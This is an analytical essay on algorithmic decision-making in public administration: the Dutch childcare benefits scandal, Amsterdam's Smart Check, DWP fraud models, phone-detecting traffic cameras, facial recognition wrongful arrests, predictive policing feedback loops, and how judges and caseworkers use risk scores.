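The model was only one way families came under suspicion. In 2013, after a gang had obtained benefits for people from Bulgaria who did not live in the country, the administration set up a team to pursue organised fraud. The team investigated whole childminding agencies. In a 2014 case that the national ombudsman later examined, officials stopped payments to 232 families connected with one agency without first establishing what each family had done.

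The heaviest losses came from the way officials and courts applied the law. Suppose a year of childcare cost 10,000 euros, of which the state paid 9,000 and the parents owed 1,000. If the parents could document only 900 euros of their share, they might have to return the entire 9,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld this all-or-nothing reading until October 2019. Officials also labelled many parents as having acted intentionally or with gross negligence, often on weak evidence, which shut them out of the normal repayment plans.

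According to the Pulitzer Center article, nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, were wrongly accused over six years. The affair put families into debt and pushed some into poverty. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called it an unprecedented injustice and criticised the tax administration, ministers, parliament and the administrative courts. The government resigned in January 2021.

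*The Limits of Ethical AI* gives the algorithm "a leading role", which fairly describes how some families came under suspicion. The use of nationality made that selection discriminatory. But the algorithm explains the debts less convincingly. A perfectly accurate model would still have led officials to parents who were 100 euros short, and the all-or-nothing rule would still have cost them 9,000 euros. Under a proportionate rule, a biased flag would have led to an unfair check and a small correction. Repairing only the law, however, would have left parents without Dutch nationality facing more checks than others.

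### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 and wanted to avoid such failures. At the time, a caseworker read each welfare application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city hoped the model would flag fewer people, find more real problems, prevent up to 125 residents from facing debt collection, and save 2.4 million euros a year.

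The city chose a type of model that lets people see how each input affects the score. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an enforcement employee. *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, describes how this employee first checked whether the application needed investigating. If it did, a second employee investigated and a third made the final decision.

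The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data protection officer approved the project, but the Participation Council, an advisory committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, objected. In response, the city dropped some inputs, including age, but in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

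To test the model for bias, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine those the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city also checked its caseworkers' own decisions for bias, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers had more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals. The model more often wrongly flagged men and people without Dutch nationality, and it was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one.

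Whether these results counted as bias against migrants depended on the measure. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the original model, and the table shows them for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
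| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but harder on Dutch applicants by the last, because flags against them were more often mistaken. Judging by the figures, about 47 per cent of the Dutch applicants in this data and 60 per cent of the others were labelled "investigation-worthy", so no imperfect model could have equalised every measure. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly.

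The city then reweighted the training data. Among applications labelled investigation-worthy, it gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western nationality. It did the reverse for the other applications. Afterwards the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of both groups. But the gap between them in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tried to close. Complete equality is mathematically impossible, but a better model can still reduce several gaps at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far in concluding that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another.

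The city then tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications over several months in 2023. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that deserved scrutiny. Its bias had also reversed. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants, and women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. With a sample of this size, some of the reversal may have been due to chance.

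The threshold was probably part of the problem. More than half of the cases in the training data were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in the ordinary process. A threshold that suits the training data will therefore flag too many people in the ordinary process. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have raised the threshold, but sees no comparably simple explanation for the new bias.

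In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later explained that it would have been very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The project's manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted to test the model for about another year but accepted that the city could not rule out that it discriminated. The city estimated that it had spent around 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 for Deloitte.

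When the city ended the pilot, it returned to relying on caseworkers whose decisions it had also found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". The objection is fair, but the model's poor performance was reason enough to stop, because investigating more people without finding problems any more reliably defeated the project's purpose. The choice of fairness measure was largely up to staff. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, learned of Smart Check only in the month the pilot was due to start, years into its development. She thought the council should first have debated what profiling it considered justified.

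### Choosing Universal Credit claims for review

DWP's fairness assessment of its advances model for the year to March 2025 found that claimants aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely as those aged 35 to 44 to have a request flagged. However, officials were only 0.58 times as likely to reject the older group's flagged requests. The department concluded that the model was not working well for some age groups and decided to retrain it. It saw minimal concern about discrimination and kept using the model.

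Officials rejected about the same share of flagged requests from non-UK nationals as from UK nationals. The department found this inconsistent with the model flagging non-UK nationals more often, and gave it as another reason for retraining. Non-UK nationals were also more than twice as likely to have a request flagged and then approved, which is close to the measure that worried Amsterdam. The department could not test for race or most other protected characteristics because too few of the flagged claimants had answered its equality questions.

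The model's benefits are modest. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), the department's top civil servant told MPs that over three years the model had led officials to reject about 7,000 requests and had directly saved less than £5 million. The department credits its wider set of controls with preventing much more fraud, but it does not check random requests to measure exactly what share is fraudulent.

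A much larger programme, Targeted Case Reviews, is now testing the same approach. Its staff check whether existing Universal Credit claims are correct. DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) reports more than a million reviews between the programme's start in 2022 and March 2025. Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024) records a minister telling Parliament in December 2024 that the department did not use algorithmic risk scores to select these cases. By October 2025 the department had four further machine learning models in development and testing, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025).

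In November 2026 the department was live-testing a model that selects Universal Credit claims for review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports the department's assurance that the model only helps to choose cases and that staff make all decisions. Researchers have warned that it could disadvantage some claimants. A month earlier, in an answer published in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department had said that no AI model referred claims "directly for fraud investigation". The two statements are compatible because a review is not formally a fraud investigation, although it may lead to one.

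Whom this model flags depends on what it predicts. A claim at risk of being incorrect may involve fraud, but Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*, a guide from a British advice organisation, explains that the claimant may also be receiving too much or too little by mistake. A model that predicts any error could find people whom the department owes money, while one that predicts savings would miss them.

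A broader target also makes a model look better. In 2024–25, staff found that 20 per cent of the claims they reviewed were incorrect. At that base rate, the model from the housing benefit example would have a precision of 80 per cent instead of 13.9 per cent, even though it would be no better at telling people apart. Many of the claims it correctly flagged would contain only honest mistakes, so a department that treated them all as suspected fraud would suspect many confused people of a crime.

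The promise that staff make all decisions doesn't cover the choice of whom to review, because it applies only once a review has begun. Being reviewed is a burden, since even claimants whose claims are correct may have to find documents and worry about losing money. To control whom the model selects, officials would have to set its target and threshold themselves and use randomly selected claims to check whom it picks and misses.

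## Connecting surveillance to penalties

When a model selects a benefit claimant for review, the claimant usually deals with an official before losing any money. In traffic enforcement and policing, a sensor can supply both the suspicion and the evidence, and the person may not find out until a fine arrives in the post or an officer comes to the door.

### From sensor to sanction

Five steps connect a sensor to a penalty. The sensor captures an event, and software matches the recording to a database entry, such as a number plate or a face. The software then classifies the recording as a possible offence or not. The authority identifies the person responsible, then calculates and imposes the penalty. A person checking the process has to look at something different at each step, as the table shows for a camera that detects phone use at the wheel.

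| Step | Possible error | What a person could do to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | The camera stands in the wrong place | Compare its location with the roster |
| Match | Software misreads the number plate | Compare the car in the photo with the registered model |
| Classify | Another object looks like a phone | Look for an innocent explanation |
| Identify | The registered keeper was not driving | Ask the keeper who was |
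| Penalise | Software applies the wrong penalty | Recalculate a sample by hand |

Some of these errors have led to fines for drivers. PhoneArena's *Phone camera confusion leads to a hefty fine for this driver* describes the case of David Knight, a British man who received a fine in 2021 after a camera wrongly linked a picture to his number plate, KN19TER. Anyone comparing the picture with his car would probably have noticed the mistake.

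Errors in the penalty are easier to miss, because the photo may show a real offence and checking it would not reveal that the penalty is wrong. According to GovTech Review's *Fault uncovered in camera detection program* (2023), Queensland's system wrongly gave drivers double demerit points for passenger seatbelt offences between November 2021 and August 2023, and a few drivers had their licences suspended as a result.

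### Cameras that look for phones

Dutch police use MONOcam, a system made up of a video camera and a laptop. According to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the software finds a vehicle's number plate and then its windscreen, and searches the driver's side for hands, mobile devices and phone holders. If it detects a hand with a device that is not in a holder, it saves the photos. An employee reviews them, and the police immediately delete the data from any case the employee rejects.

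Two Australian states have published figures for each stage of a similar process. Victoria's are in *Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers* (2026), by its auditor-general's office (VAGO), and Queensland's are in the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025). Both states' cameras also check for missing seatbelts.

| Stage | Victoria, per 1,000 vehicles | Queensland, 2024 |
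|---|---|---|
| Analysis by software | 1,000 | 208.4 million |
| Review by the contractor's staff | 147 | 2.7 million |
| Review by police or revenue office | 7 | 137,000 |
| Fines | 6 | 114,000 |

The Victorian figures cover 31.4 million vehicles between July 2023 and September 2025. Queensland counts assessments instead of vehicles because the software may check one photo for both offences. In both states, the contractor's staff rejected about 95 per cent of the images the software passed to them. The officials who made the final decision then rejected roughly one in seven of the remaining cases in Victoria and one in six in Queensland.

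The agencies can use a low threshold because people check the results. Without those checks they would need a higher one, so these rates don't mean that the software alone would fine more than 20 innocent drivers for every guilty one.

A high rejection rate also does not show that reviewers catch every mistake. In October 2023 a Dutch camera photographed Tim Hanssen, who works with AI, scratching his head while driving. AI Incident Database's *Incident 860* records that he was fined 380 euros plus 9 euros in costs. The Jerusalem Post's *AI falsely accuses, fines artificial intelligence expert of using phone while driving* (2024) points out that an officer would have had to look at the photo and approve the fine. Hanssen suspected that the software treated any hand near the head as holding a phone. He filed an appeal, which could take up to 26 weeks.

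Another Dutch driver was fined 439 euros after a traffic camera mistook the ice pack she was holding to her cheek for a phone. Her wisdom teeth had been removed the day before (PetaPixel's *Dutch Woman Fined $500 After Traffic Camera Mistakes Ice Pack for Phone* (2025)). In Queensland, a man received a A$1,161 fine notice for allegedly having a phone on his lap, but the phone was in a windscreen mount (CarExpert's *How did AI and humans get this mobile phone fine so wrong*).

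The Queensland reviewer could have seen the mistake in the picture. Hanssen's photo was probably harder to judge, because a still image does not always show whether a hand is empty. An officer who had stopped him could have asked him. In Victoria, two of the contractor's staff judge each image independently. If they disagree, a team leader decides. Staff can also reject an image when the object might be something else, such as a wallet. VAGO found that this process works as intended and reduces the risk of wrong fines.

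VAGO could not establish whether the cameras make the roads safer. By June 2025 the programme had raised about A$89 million in fines, more than the A$81 million forecast, but the department running it had collected no baseline data on crashes involving phones or seatbelts. The share of road users breaking these rules fell from 0.69 to 0.47 per cent in two years, according to a government website. In surveys, however, the share of drivers who admitted using a phone was the same in 2024 as in 2022, at about half. An independent evaluation also found that camera fines change offenders' behaviour less than a fine from an officer or a court appearance does. The Dutch register lists a related drawback of MONOcam, that nobody speaks to the driver at the time.

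### When every breach is caught

When sensors make detection easy, enforcement shifts towards the behaviour they can detect. Dutch authorities caught 248,020 people using a phone while driving or cycling in 2025, about 80,000 more than in 2024. Dutch News' *Many more are caught using phone in traffic thanks to camera* (2026) attributes about 73,000 of the fines to a new type of camera. Total traffic fines fell from 8 million to 7.5 million because the authorities were replacing monitoring equipment. Neither change is strong evidence of how people drove. A camera can detect a phone in a driver's hand, but not that the driver has slept for only three hours, which may be just as dangerous.

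Sensors can also change what officers do. Joh (2022), in *The Unexpected Consequences of Automation in Policing*, argues that acoustic gunshot detectors did this in Chicago, and that critics overlook the effect if they consider only the technology's errors.

A rule written for occasional enforcement becomes much harsher when cameras catch every breach. Suppose a legislature set a fine of 200 euros at a time when police caught one breach in 100. The average cost of a breach was then 2 euros:

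expected penalty = chance of detection × fine

If cameras catch every breach, the average cost of a breach rises to the full fine of 200 euros, although nobody has voted to change the fine. If each offence also adds four demerit points and drivers lose their licence at twelve, a driver photographed committing three offences in one week can lose it before the first letter arrives.

*Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) argues that governments should deliberately preserve some inefficiency. Legislators wrote many laws assuming that officials would show leniency, and the cost and slowness of human work protect people from perfect enforcement of those laws. The paper proposes that anyone who automates one part of the process should preserve or increase inefficiency elsewhere. For example, a city with cameras on every road to catch drivers using phones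 might still require an officer to decide on each fine. Hot Air's *Why robocops need to be less efficient than human cops* (2014) reports a further argument, that breaking the law is sometimes necessary for social change and that automation could make this impossible.

Leniency can also be unfair. An officer who stops one speeding car in fifty chooses which one, and may be influenced by the driver's age or skin colour, whereas a camera photographs every vehicle that passes. Influential people who are fined too may press for the repeal of a bad rule they never noticed while officers were waving them through. Leniency also has victims. Hot Air considers a program that would ticket only one speeder in four, and asks what the police would tell the family of someone killed by a speeder they had not ticketed.

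Enforcing the law evenly is fairer in principle, but cameras do so only on the roads where they are installed. Police choose the sites in Victoria, and VAGO found no accident records for 15 of the 33 sites it sampled. Much of the leniency that Hartzog and colleagues value also does not depend on inefficient enforcement. A legislature can give every driver the same leniency by lowering the fine, publishing a tolerance or requiring a warning for a first offence. Victoria sent only advisory letters during the three-month trial of its cameras. The case for keeping an officer's judgment is stronger for circumstances that nobody can list in advance.

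*Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2024) extends the concern about total enforcement to crime in general. It deals with digital searches, such as facial recognition, that identify a suspect from the details of a crime, and argues that they endanger society because they detect crime too well.

### Facial recognition and arrests

Most documented cases of harm from facial recognition involve the opposite problem, police arresting the wrong person. The software turns each face into a list of numbers and calculates how similar two lists are. An operator sets a match threshold, and the software returns the stored photos that score above it. As with fraud scores, a higher threshold means fewer false matches but more missed true matches, especially if the image is blurred. Some systems instead return a fixed number of the closest faces, so they produce a candidate even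 if the culprit is not in the database.

The number of false matches also depends on the size of the database. If *N* is the number of stored faces belonging to other people, and *m* is the chance that any one of them scores above the threshold, then:

expected false matches = *N* × *m*

Suppose *m* is one in a million. About one in every hundred searches of 10,000 photos will produce a false match, but a single search of 250 million photos will produce about 250. An investigator would be badly mistaken to read "one in a million" as the chance that a matched person is innocent.

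Robert Williams of Detroit was the first person publicly reported to have been wrongfully arrested because of a false facial recognition match. The ACLU, the civil liberties group that represented him, describes the case in *Williams v. City of Detroit*. After someone stole watches from a shop in 2018, police sent a blurry still from the surveillance video to the Michigan State Police, whose search returned Williams's expired driving licence photo as a possible match. Detroit police then put his photo in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on the same video. A detective applied for a warrant without telling the magistrate facts that would have shown how unreliable the search and the line-up were. In January 2020 officers arrested Williams in front of his wife and daughters, and he spent 30 hours in a cell.

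The line-up depended on the first piece of evidence, although it looked like a separate one. The digital rights group EFF explains that a face search finds people who resemble the suspect, so putting one of them straight into a line-up can easily mislead a witness.

Detroit settled the case in June 2024 and agreed to pay Williams $300,000, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. Its police may no longer arrest anyone solely because of a face match or a line-up that directly follows one. They may not hold such a line-up without independent evidence linking the person to the crime. The settlement also requires training on the technology's risks and four years of court supervision, according to ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy*. Fortune (2024) reports that the police must also review cases going back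 to 2017 and notify a prosecutor if they find an arrest made without independent evidence.

These rules apply only to Detroit. CBS News reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in recent years (*Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*). The true number may be higher, because a false match may come to light only if the suspect can prove an alibi. In July 2025, officers in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps on fraud and theft charges from North Dakota. She stayed in jail until a judge dismissed the charges on 24 December (Vagle, in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*). She is suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*. Burt (2026), in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes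 down to training*, describes a Nevada case that raises questions about police reliance on private security systems.

American courts are beginning to limit arrests based on face recognition. In Kentucky, police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 over a fraudulent cheque, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge let his lawsuit proceed, writing that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge also saw good reason to think the detective would not have got a warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

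The ruling came early in the case and does not establish that the detective, who denies wrongdoing, is liable. According to the complaint, his department already had a policy of treating face matches only as leads. If so, the policy failed because nobody enforced it before the arrest. The magistrate could have enforced it only with accurate information about the match.

US immigration enforcement uses face matching on the street, where there is less time for such checks. By July 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had repurposed border technology to identify people in American cities, according to Techdirt's *ICE Using Repurposed Border Facial Recognition Tech To ID Protesters* (2025). *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reported that ICE also planned to give local police an app that uses a face scan to check immigration status. Raw Story's *Unearthed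 docs show ICE plans to arm police with 'flawed' facial recognition* (2026) reports that the plan covers more than 1,200 police departments in 32 states, with a database of 250 million. Some local police had access by June 2026, according to *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026).

A detective with a face match can look for other evidence before seeking a warrant, but an officer using a face recognition app may have to decide within minutes whether to detain someone. The app can match the wrong person, or match the right person to an outdated immigration record. Looking at an identity document might reveal the first error, but somebody has to check the immigration file to find the second.

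British police also use live facial recognition, in which software compares passers-by with a watchlist and officers decide whether to stop anyone it flags. Passers-by can hardly refuse to be scanned, whereas air passengers often can at a checkpoint. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. Officers can discover a false match by checking the identity of the person they stop, but this does not show whether someone on the watchlist should be there.

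### How patrols create their own evidence

Police forces also use software to decide where to send patrols. The EU's ban on predicting crime solely from profiling applies to predictions about individuals, so it generally does not cover software that ranks places. Such software can go wrong even if every record it uses is accurate.

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but past records show 60 incidents in district A and 40 in district B. The police have one patrol, and the software always sends it to the district with more recorded incidents. The patrol logs 5 incidents a day.

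| | Records in A | Records in B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| After 10 days | 110 | 40 | 73% |
| After 30 days | 210 | 40 | 84% |

The patrol never visits B, so it cannot discover that B has just as much crime. Reports from residents only partly correct this. If residents of each district also report 2 incidents a day, after 30 days the records contain 270 incidents in A and 100 in B, and A's share is still 73 per cent. If the patrol instead alternates between the districts and residents report nothing, the records contain 135 incidents in A and 115 in B. A's share is then 54 per cent, much closer to the true 50 per cent.

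In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested this mechanism by running drug crime data from Oakland, California, through an algorithm published by the software company PredPol. Police had recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in some areas as in others, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland*. The algorithm would have sent police disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods, although surveys show that people of all races use drugs at similar rates. In a second simulation, the researchers assumed that patrols would find additional crime where the algorithm sent them, and the algorithm then selected those places more and more often.

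Motherboard's *Minority Retort* reports that Oakland's police turned the software down, so the simulation does not describe what happened there. PredPol also replied that it does not predict drug crime, because police can enforce drug laws selectively (Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*). That is a good objection to the choice of data, but it does not remove the feedback. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), from the research group where Lum worked, notes that even representative data become unrepresentative once the algorithm directs patrols and learns from what they find.

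PredPol's founders later compared their software with human analysts in Los Angeles. According to The Markup (2021), they found that the overall arrest rate for people of colour was about the same whether the software or the analysts chose the patrol areas. This suggests that the software was no worse than the analysts in that respect. It does not show that either chose the right places, since both may have relied on similarly skewed records.

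*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and Neville, 2017) proved mathematically why such loops occur. In its model, police can return to the same neighbourhoods again and again regardless of the true crime rate, and incidents reported by residents weaken the effect without eliminating it. The paper's remedy is for the software to record only some of the incidents that patrols discover, keeping a smaller share from districts where it was more likely to send a patrol. With this correction, the software can learn the true crime rates, but only if patrols visit every district at least occasionally. A police force using the rule in the example would therefore first have to start sending its patrol to B.

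## What people do with a machine's recommendation

Most systems that flag, score or photograph people leave somebody free to reject the result. The Detroit detective could have rejected the face match, and the contractor's staff who check Victoria's phone-camera photos reject about 95 per cent of them. How well this freedom protects people depends on how reviewers use it, and studies of volunteers, civil servants, judges and social workers have produced conflicting results.

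A reviewer can follow wrong advice or reject correct advice. Suppose the housing benefit agency's software recommends whether to grant each of 1,000 applications, and 100 of its recommendations are wrong. The table compares three invented reviewers.

| Reviewer | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Reads each file carefully | 80 | 20 | 40 |
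| Rejects one in ten at random | 10 | 90 | 180 |

The override rate, the share of recommendations that a reviewer rejects, is 10 per cent for both the careful reviewer and the random one. Yet the careful reviewer removes more than half of the errors, while the random one nearly doubles them. In a yes-or-no decision, each override either corrects a mistake or creates one, so review improves on the software only if more than half of the overrides are right. That is hard when the software is right nine times out of ten.

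### Volunteers and officials in experiments

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review research on risk scores in criminal courts, including a 2019 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen. Lay participants who saw an algorithm's advice predicted how defendants would behave better than those who did not, but significantly worse than the algorithm alone. Following a wrong score cannot make a person less accurate than the algorithm, so participants must have rejected good advice or given it too little weight. In another experiment in the review, after seeing the advice, participants changed their prediction in only 7 per cent of cases.

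Other research documents the opposite failure, automation bias. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites many studies in which people, including experts, overlooked a problem because an automated system gave no alert, or followed its advice despite contrary evidence. Training reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were.

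People may also follow advice when it fits what they already believe and ignore it otherwise. The public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call this selective adherence. In three experiments published in 2023, they gave people in the Netherlands advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more readily than the expert in any of the experiments. In the second, 904 participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the group of the person being assessed, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, did not show this pattern. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest had made officials more alert to discrimination.

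The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination by an AI system. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions using recommendations from either a system programmed to be fair or one that discriminated. They followed the discriminatory system as readily as the fair one. This is not very surprising, because someone who sees one applicant at a time can hardly tell that a system disfavours a whole group.

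In an experiment, the researchers know which recommendations are wrong. But unlike judges and social workers, the participants risk little by making a mistake and usually know no more about the case than the software does.

### How a recommendation changed bail in Kentucky

Agencies usually introduce a score and a recommendation together, but Kentucky introduced them separately. Before June 2011, a court officer telephoned a judge within a day of a defendant's arrival in jail, described the case, and could mention whether a checklist had rated the defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. A new law then recommended that judges not require money bail from anyone at low or moderate risk. The checklist stayed the same, and a judge could depart from the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

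*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) analysed about 131,000 cases from before and after the change. Decisions not to require money rose by 50 per cent relative to high-risk cases, to which the recommendation did not apply. Part of this increase may have come from judges who had previously ignored the risk level and now had to consider it. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the level in about 80 per cent of cases. After adjusting for the other cases, she found the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in cases just below the high-risk cut-off.

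Most of these judges learned nothing new about a defendant's risk, so better prediction cannot explain the change. Albright attributes it to how judges are blamed for mistakes. The public sees the mistake when a defendant released without bail commits a crime, but nobody finds out when a judge jails someone who would have behaved well. A recommendation to be lenient lets the judge share the blame for a bad outcome with the legislature. In McLaughlin and Spiess's (2022) mathematical model of the same effect, a recommendation becomes a default, and departing from it carries a penalty.

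The cut-off was a policy choice. On the 24-point checklist, the law recommended leniency for every score below 14, which covered 90 per cent of cases. Judges had previously been lenient in only 32 per cent, and a cut-off of 4 would have matched their practice. The legislature used the recommendation to change what judges did without taking away their discretion. Agencies can also use recommendations to discourage leniency, as US Immigration and Customs Enforcement did when it removed its tool's option to recommend release. Albright notes that the agency's risk predictions changed at the same time, which makes the effect of the removal hard to isolate.

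In Kentucky, the effect faded. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but more than half of this gain had disappeared by 2016. The American Constitution Society (2018) found that the tool had little or no effect on how many people were in jail and that judges varied widely in how closely they followed it. Albright found that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judges who resist such tools, reports that the reform widened the racial gap in releases.

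### When judges overrule the score

In 2003, Virginia introduced a tool that recommends alternatives to prison for low-risk offenders. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges often departed from its advice. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary of the results, a defendant's age, marital status and employment were linked to more lenient departures, while Black defendants received longer sentences. The tool's influence declined over time. In a simulation, following every recommendation shortened sentences and sent fewer people to prison, but slightly increased reoffending.

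It is hard to say how many of the Virginia departures were mistakes, because sentencing judges may consider punishment and deterrence as well as risk. Mistakes are easier to identify in bail decisions where the law allows judges to consider only whether a defendant will miss court or commit a new offence.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. An algorithm recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to detain, or 18 per cent overall.

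To test whether these overrides helped, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 of 100 defendants, they compared misconduct among those 80 with the misconduct expected among the 80 with the lowest scores. A lenient judge therefore did not look worse merely for releasing more people. As in the New York bail study, the records did not show how jailed defendants would have behaved, so the researchers estimated this from judges who released nearly all defendants with similar scores.

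On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. About 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the rest did better. Nearly 70 per cent of judges would have done better to choose their overrides by flipping a coin.

Both groups of judges used the score similarly but differed in how they used everything else. Less accurate judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to warnings from court officers that a defendant might be dangerous. They also detained more low-risk people after hearing about an unrelated defendant's arrest for a violent crime. In a survey, the more accurate judges attached more importance to mental health, addiction and money, while the less accurate ones attached more to demographic factors such as race.

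These results are strong evidence that judges reject good advice. A court can't use them to decide which judges to trust, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise. Also, most of the recorded misconduct was new arrests, which depend partly on where the police patrol.

The first randomised trial in a court gave a different result. Across 1,891 cases, Kosuke Imai and colleagues randomly varied whether the court saw a widely used pretrial score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that decisions agreed with the score's recommendation 70 per cent of the time when it was available, but that neither kind of error differed significantly whether or not the court saw the score. A possible reason, according to a later analysis, is that the score alone made more mistakes than the unaided judge and would have led to cash bail unnecessarily often, so rejecting its advice may have been sensible.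 However, Grimon and Mills (2025) point out in *Better Together?* that the trial evaluated only one judge.

### Child protection workers

Grimon and Mills ran a larger trial in a Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers decide each morning which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random set of families, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the authorities would take the child into foster care within two years. The model drew mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and did not use the new allegation. The team read the allegation aloud before anyone looked up the score.

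The trial followed 4,681 children. Those whose teams could see the score went on to have 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, and did better on an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment. Yet the teams did not investigate more families overall or high scorers more often. Their notes suggest that the score saved them from piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed. Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the score also did better than the score would have done alone.

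The evidence is good but not conclusive. At the usual threshold, the improvement in the index was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046) and the fall in injuries narrowly missed significance (p = 0.068). The researchers had registered the six kinds of visit in advance, but not the index that combined them. The trial also found no clear change in how often people reported the same children again. Without the score, teams investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children. This gap largely disappeared with the score, but the sample included only about 170 Black children.

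Social workers can also notice bad scores. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault caused a similar tool to display wrong scores for some calls to a child abuse hotline. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova found that call workers were less likely to follow the tool when it misestimated the risk. Green, who is skeptical of most human oversight, accepts that staff there overrode many errors. Such a fault may be easier to catch than a flaw in the model itself, because the displayed score does not fit the records workers can look up.

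### Why the findings clash

Much of the difference seems to come from the information reviewers have that the software lacks. The Colorado teams knew the allegation, which was often decisive. A child with no history and a clear allegation of sexual abuse gets a low score, but state law still requires an investigation. The bail judges usually decided before the hearing, using a report that listed the algorithm's inputs and a few other details, which distracted most of the judges.

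The quality of the advice also matters. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of more than 100 experiments, which found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combinations lost performance where the AI was better and gained where the human was better. Wilson and colleagues infer that improving a model may lead to poorer outcomes. That does not follow, because the review compared each combination with the better partner, and people who do worse than an algorithm can still do better with its advice than without it, as Green and Chen's participants did.

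Good advice can, however, make people less attentive. In Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, recruiters who worked with a lower-quality AI learned to use it better and improved their own performance. This effect came mainly from the more experienced recruiters. Reviewers in government offices may also become less attentive as the recommendations they check improve. If the share of wrong recommendations falls from one in ten to one in 200, a reviewer has little reason to expect a mistake in the next file.

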